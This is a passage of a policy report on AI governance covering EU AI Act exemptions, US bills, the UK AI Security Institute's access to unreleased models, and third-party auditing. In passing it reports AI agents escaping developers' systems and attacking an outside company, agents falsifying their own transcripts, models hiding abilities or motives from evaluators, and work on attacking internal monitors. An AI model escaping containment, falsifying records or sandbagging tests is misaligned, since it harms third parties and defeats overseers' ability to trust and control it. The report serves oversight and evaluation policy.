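A separate exemption covers models developed and used only for scientific research. Pistillo thinks it is narrow, since a general-purpose model rarely has just one purpose, and the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. He looks for a possible dividing line in EU chemicals law, which treats work as scientific research only if it is done on a small scale and under controlled conditions. OpenAI's test would be hard to defend as scientific research by that standard, but EU courts may not apply a rule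 about chemicals to software.

The exemption for testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose. What happened seems to match the phrase "real-world conditions" but not that definition, because OpenAI and Anthropic both believed that their models had no internet access. The exception might fit somewhat better for an exercise that deliberately allowed internet access, such as the UK institute's.

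The exemption covers testing before a model is on the market, so it is a much weaker defence for a model that was already on sale when it attacked someone. A company could therefore be liable for a breach by a commercial model but not for a worse one by a more capable prototype. That would be bad for safety, since testers usually know least about the newest models.

There is still a reasonable case for some exemption, because developers need to discover dangerous behaviour early and heavy duties on every experiment could discourage them from looking. But lawmakers could exempt contained experiments and still require a report when one harms an outsider. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

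Politics may affect the outcome too. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase those tensions, according to Bloomberg.

### Three proposals in the US Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would continue to apply.

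| Proposal | Main point of government intervention |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | When the government judges a model dangerous; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Before release, which would require approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | During development, through government evaluators inside companies and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

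For the model in the six-week example, the MONITOR Act would have its main effect at the end of week 6. The government could stop a dangerous release, but staff would already have used the model for weeks. If approval took months, the company could keep using the model internally, so the requirement might lengthen the period with the least outside scrutiny. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators could examine the model in week 1 or earlier. That draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, giving them a reason to prevent breaches before release.

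Delay is the main drawback of requiring approval. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days. If five developers each released models at that pace, a regulator would receive a new one about every 22 days. If each review took six weeks, about two would be under way at any time. A well-staffed office could manage that, but releases can come faster than the estimate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about 75 days apart.

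A regulator also has to decide what to examine. Gomez and colleagues find that audits of a model give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most, go out of date fastest and cause the most delay. Checks on a company's monitoring, security and decision-making stay valid longer because those practices change less often. A regulator with few experts could therefore check monitoring and containment regularly and save full tests for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. Evaluators based inside companies could do both, but the government would have to compete with those companies for staff.

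Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, giving a new agency time to hire people and build tests. But at the UK institute's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about fourteenfold in that time.

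## Outside evaluators: access, timing and independence

Outside evaluators usually test an unreleased model at its developer's invitation. NPR reports that no law requires third-party evaluation, so the developer largely decides who tests a model, for how long and with what access. The UK's AISI has had better access than most, but no company has to keep providing it.

### The UK institute's voluntary arrangement

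AISI is not a regulator, and Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that it can't approve or ban a model. Developers give it access before release under voluntary agreements. Its researchers test the model, often without many of the public version's restrictions, and share the results so that the developer can strengthen its safeguards.

According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, government testing may give a developer a fuller picture of its model than its own tests do, and it lets the government learn early what new models can do. Government testers can also draw on national-security expertise. AISI did not think its tests could certify a model as safe, because the science was too new.

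AISI began testing unreleased models within a few months of its founding in November 2023. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. That August, NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give the American institute, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and AISI announced these tests in November and December 2024. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

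In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes AISI as explaining that no organisation outside the US had the model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US government had reviewed them (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

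Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that, according to a senior official, the US government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. This precaution is reasonable for a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, but British defenders need time to prepare too. If the American review lasts until launch day, AISI can test the model only after its release.

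On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Gemini 4 Argon, from Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, which almost certainly required OpenAI's help.

Narayan avoided presenting the access as permanent. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, criticised the government's wider plans because they place "no obligation on AI developers". AISI's access therefore depends on the goodwill of the companies and, for American models, of the US government.

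### What each kind of access reveals

An evaluator who gets a model early may still learn little if the developer provides only the finished product.

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product responds to ordinary users and attackers | A refusal may hide an ability |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do | The model may not try its best |
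| Reasoning traces | Whether the model suspected a test or planned to cheat | The written reasoning may leave out or disguise a motive |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether extra training brings out hidden skills; signs of deception missing from the text | Researchers can interpret only part of the activity |
| Internal documents and logs | Whether the company's tests, alarms and incidents match its public account | The company may select the records, or the records may be wrong |
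| Staff interviews | How people made decisions and whether they followed the written rules | Staff may forget details or protect their employer |

An evaluator often needs several kinds of access at once. For example, an evaluator can measure how much protection a model's safeguards add by testing the model with and without them.

Wijk and colleagues used logs and reasoning traces to challenge OpenAI's first explanation of the attack on Hugging Face. But an investigator would probably have to interview the on-call staff to learn why they let the run continue after the June alarm.

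Some evaluators also want access to a model's internal workings. Apollo Research's *Global Policy* page lists a 2026 publication on the need for this "deeper, white-box access" to keep up with threats of losing control of AI. Such access becomes more important as models get better at recognising tests.

AISI already examines more than finished models. It has attacked the internal monitors that some developers use on their own AI agents, and published early lessons from that work in July 2026.

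### Days or weeks of testing

Limited time restricts what an evaluator can find, even with excellent access. In 2024 AISI described three tiers of testing, in which a worrying or surprising result in one tier leads to testing in the next.

| Tier | Work | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests on many subjects | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out abilities, new attacks, some expert red teaming | 1–2 weeks |
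| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes with trials of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

AISI cautioned that the light tests have low accuracy and may not bring out a model's best performance. Completing all three tiers would probably take more than a month.

According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Outside evaluators often get far less. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra's biology skills before release, narrowed the scope of its assessment, and then received only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

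Four days is enough to run automated tests but leaves almost no time to investigate a surprising result. A short window therefore works worst for a model that has improved sharply, the kind that most needs testing.

Long tasks make the problem worse. A typical attempt by GPT-6 Astra at AISI's Zero Energy range took 42.6 hours, so an evaluator with six calendar days could run only three attempts one after another. If a model succeeds half the time, three attempts will all fail one time in eight, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task. The evaluator can avoid this by running many attempts at once, but then needs enough computing power, secure environments and people to read the transcripts.

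Outside evaluators can also publish important findings after a launch. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the date on GPT-6 Astra's system card, AISI reported that in simulations the model attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI may have told OpenAI sooner, but customers were already using the model when the public found out.

Starting tests earlier would help more than delaying every launch by a month. In 2024 AISI suggested testing a model when it overtakes the previous best model during training, and again after major updates or when outsiders discover new ways to bring out its abilities. Evaluators could then do some of the slow work, such as designing tasks and running trials with people, before the near-final version is ready. They would still have to repeat key tests on that version.

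### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) includes both access and time in a broader proposal for audits. It defines an audit as a third party's rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. The auditor would also judge the company's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

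An audit would cover the whole company, including its internal use of models. It would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Evidence the auditor needs | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests and information about a particular system, much of it supplied by the company | The best current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
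| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a review of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Evidence on all relevant systems, processes and risks, with still fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

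OpenAI says it monitors every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models. To check this, an AAL-1 auditor might, for example, attack the monitor and accept the company's list of runs. An AAL-2 auditor might also read the records of past alarms and interview the people who handled them. An AAL-3 auditor could compare the list with records of the company's computing use to find missing runs. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that the company hadn't hidden a group of machines or altered the records.

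The highest level is useful even when a company is honest, because its records can still be unreliable. Anthropic's first search of its old tests missed a breach, and OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts. An auditor able to detect deliberate deception would also catch some of these problems.

Under the proposal, auditors would state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions change. Auditors might review a company's safety management in depth at intervals and its models after a major release or incident, while automated checks run continuously on its software settings.

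Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the field's growth. This is a reason to examine objections to the proposal closely, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### Confidentiality, security, cost and expertise

A developer may not want outsiders to see its training methods or the weaknesses in its defences. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. A developer could show its most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises, under a nondisclosure agreement, and the auditors could publish a redacted report. This would address most of the objection, but the public would have to trust the auditors about what they removed from the report.

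Internal auditors can see even more. Gomez and colleagues describe a team that has unrestricted access to company information and reports to the board, not to the managers whose work it checks. Such a team could watch a long training run from start to finish. But it would still work for the company, so it can complement an outside audit but can't replace one.

Security is a harder objection, because evaluators have caused some of the incidents they are meant to prevent. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that the testing firm Irregular was evaluating the agents in several of the 2026 escapes. After its own incident in July, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and worked on its security with the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October,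 announced that AISI could resume most of its testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both released major models during the pause.

These cases are a good reason to require evaluators to meet the same security standards as developers, but a weaker reason to keep evaluators out, because OpenAI's agents escaped from OpenAI's own systems. For many tests, evaluators also don't need a copy of the weights, because they can use a model that stays on the developer's servers.

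Running a test can be cheap. At the typical price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, its 12 runs on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000 in total. Most of the expense is the skilled labour needed to build the range. Evaluators could share that cost by reusing each other's software. AISI gives away its testing framework, Inspect, though many of the tasks have to stay private.

The shortage of experts may be the most serious obstacle. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that supports independent verification, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Brundage and colleagues suggest forming consortia and accrediting auditors. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, which would make auditors more independent but shrink an already small pool of recruits. Starting with the few most advanced developers, as Brundage and colleagues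 recommend for AAL-2, would therefore be sensible.

### Payment, friendship and publication

A developer that can withdraw access has influence over an evaluator even if it pays the evaluator nothing. METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees, and it chooses its own research methods. AISI is a public body, but developers have the same influence over it.

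Evaluators can also have personal ties to developers. METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and it disclosed that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have encountered developers during their careers. It is therefore more realistic to require evaluators to disclose their connections than to require that they have none.

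In mid-September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. This could solve the problem of four-day tests, because the evaluators would be there throughout development. But Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so a damaging report from its evaluators could hurt sales in another part of the firm. Neither company addressed this possible commercial conflict in its press release.

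Publication terms matter as much as payment. No common standard sets what an evaluator's report must include. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites, and those who follow AEF-1 answer questions about their conflicts of interest and working conditions. Outsiders learned about SecureBio's four days through such disclosures. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of work that uses non-public information. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" and that only legal requirements would change this.

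### The companies' September pledge

That same month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary pledge at a meeting with President Trump. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* sets out its four parts. Each company promises to:

- put strong internal controls on its models' abilities and behaviour
- give an internal team the power to carry them out
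- have an external auditor assess both of these
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the team and examine the auditor's reports

The pledge goes further than many pre-release tests because it covers how a company manages risk as well as what a model can do. It also gives the board a source of information other than the managers in charge of the product. But the auditor mainly examines the company's controls, so a firm could pass an audit without giving any outsider several weeks to test its newest model.

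Companies also choose their own auditors, who don't need a government licence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this as a strength because it avoids slow and rigid licensing. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company could shop for a lenient auditor. They recommend standard contract terms and a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the US. Their approach seems safer in a field where few auditors have established reputations, though it would take time to set up.

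The pledge has some force. The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that publicly promised an audit and then failed to hold one. The federal practices of October 2026 add some pressure, though they are also voluntary. They recommend that outside auditors assess how companies control and monitor their agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

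### The UK institute's call for new practices

On 12 October, the day of Narayan's announcement, AISI called for new technical practices and controls during development. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, especially because risks now emerge while developers are still building a model. AISI wants to work with developers and technical bodies such as CAISSI to establish good practice, which could later become the basis for formal standards.

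AISI isn't trying to impose requirements. Developers may be more willing to share details of their failures with a partner than with a regulator, and the institute can revise its advice faster than a legislature can change a law. But companies that object to the advice or find it too expensive can ignore it. Access during development would also require more trust than a pre-release test, since the institute might see unfinished models and secret training methods.

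On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check whether developers were managing their risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluations and made its expertise available to other countries. AISI is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

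Better access would not remove the technical limits on what evaluators can establish. AISI warned in a letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.
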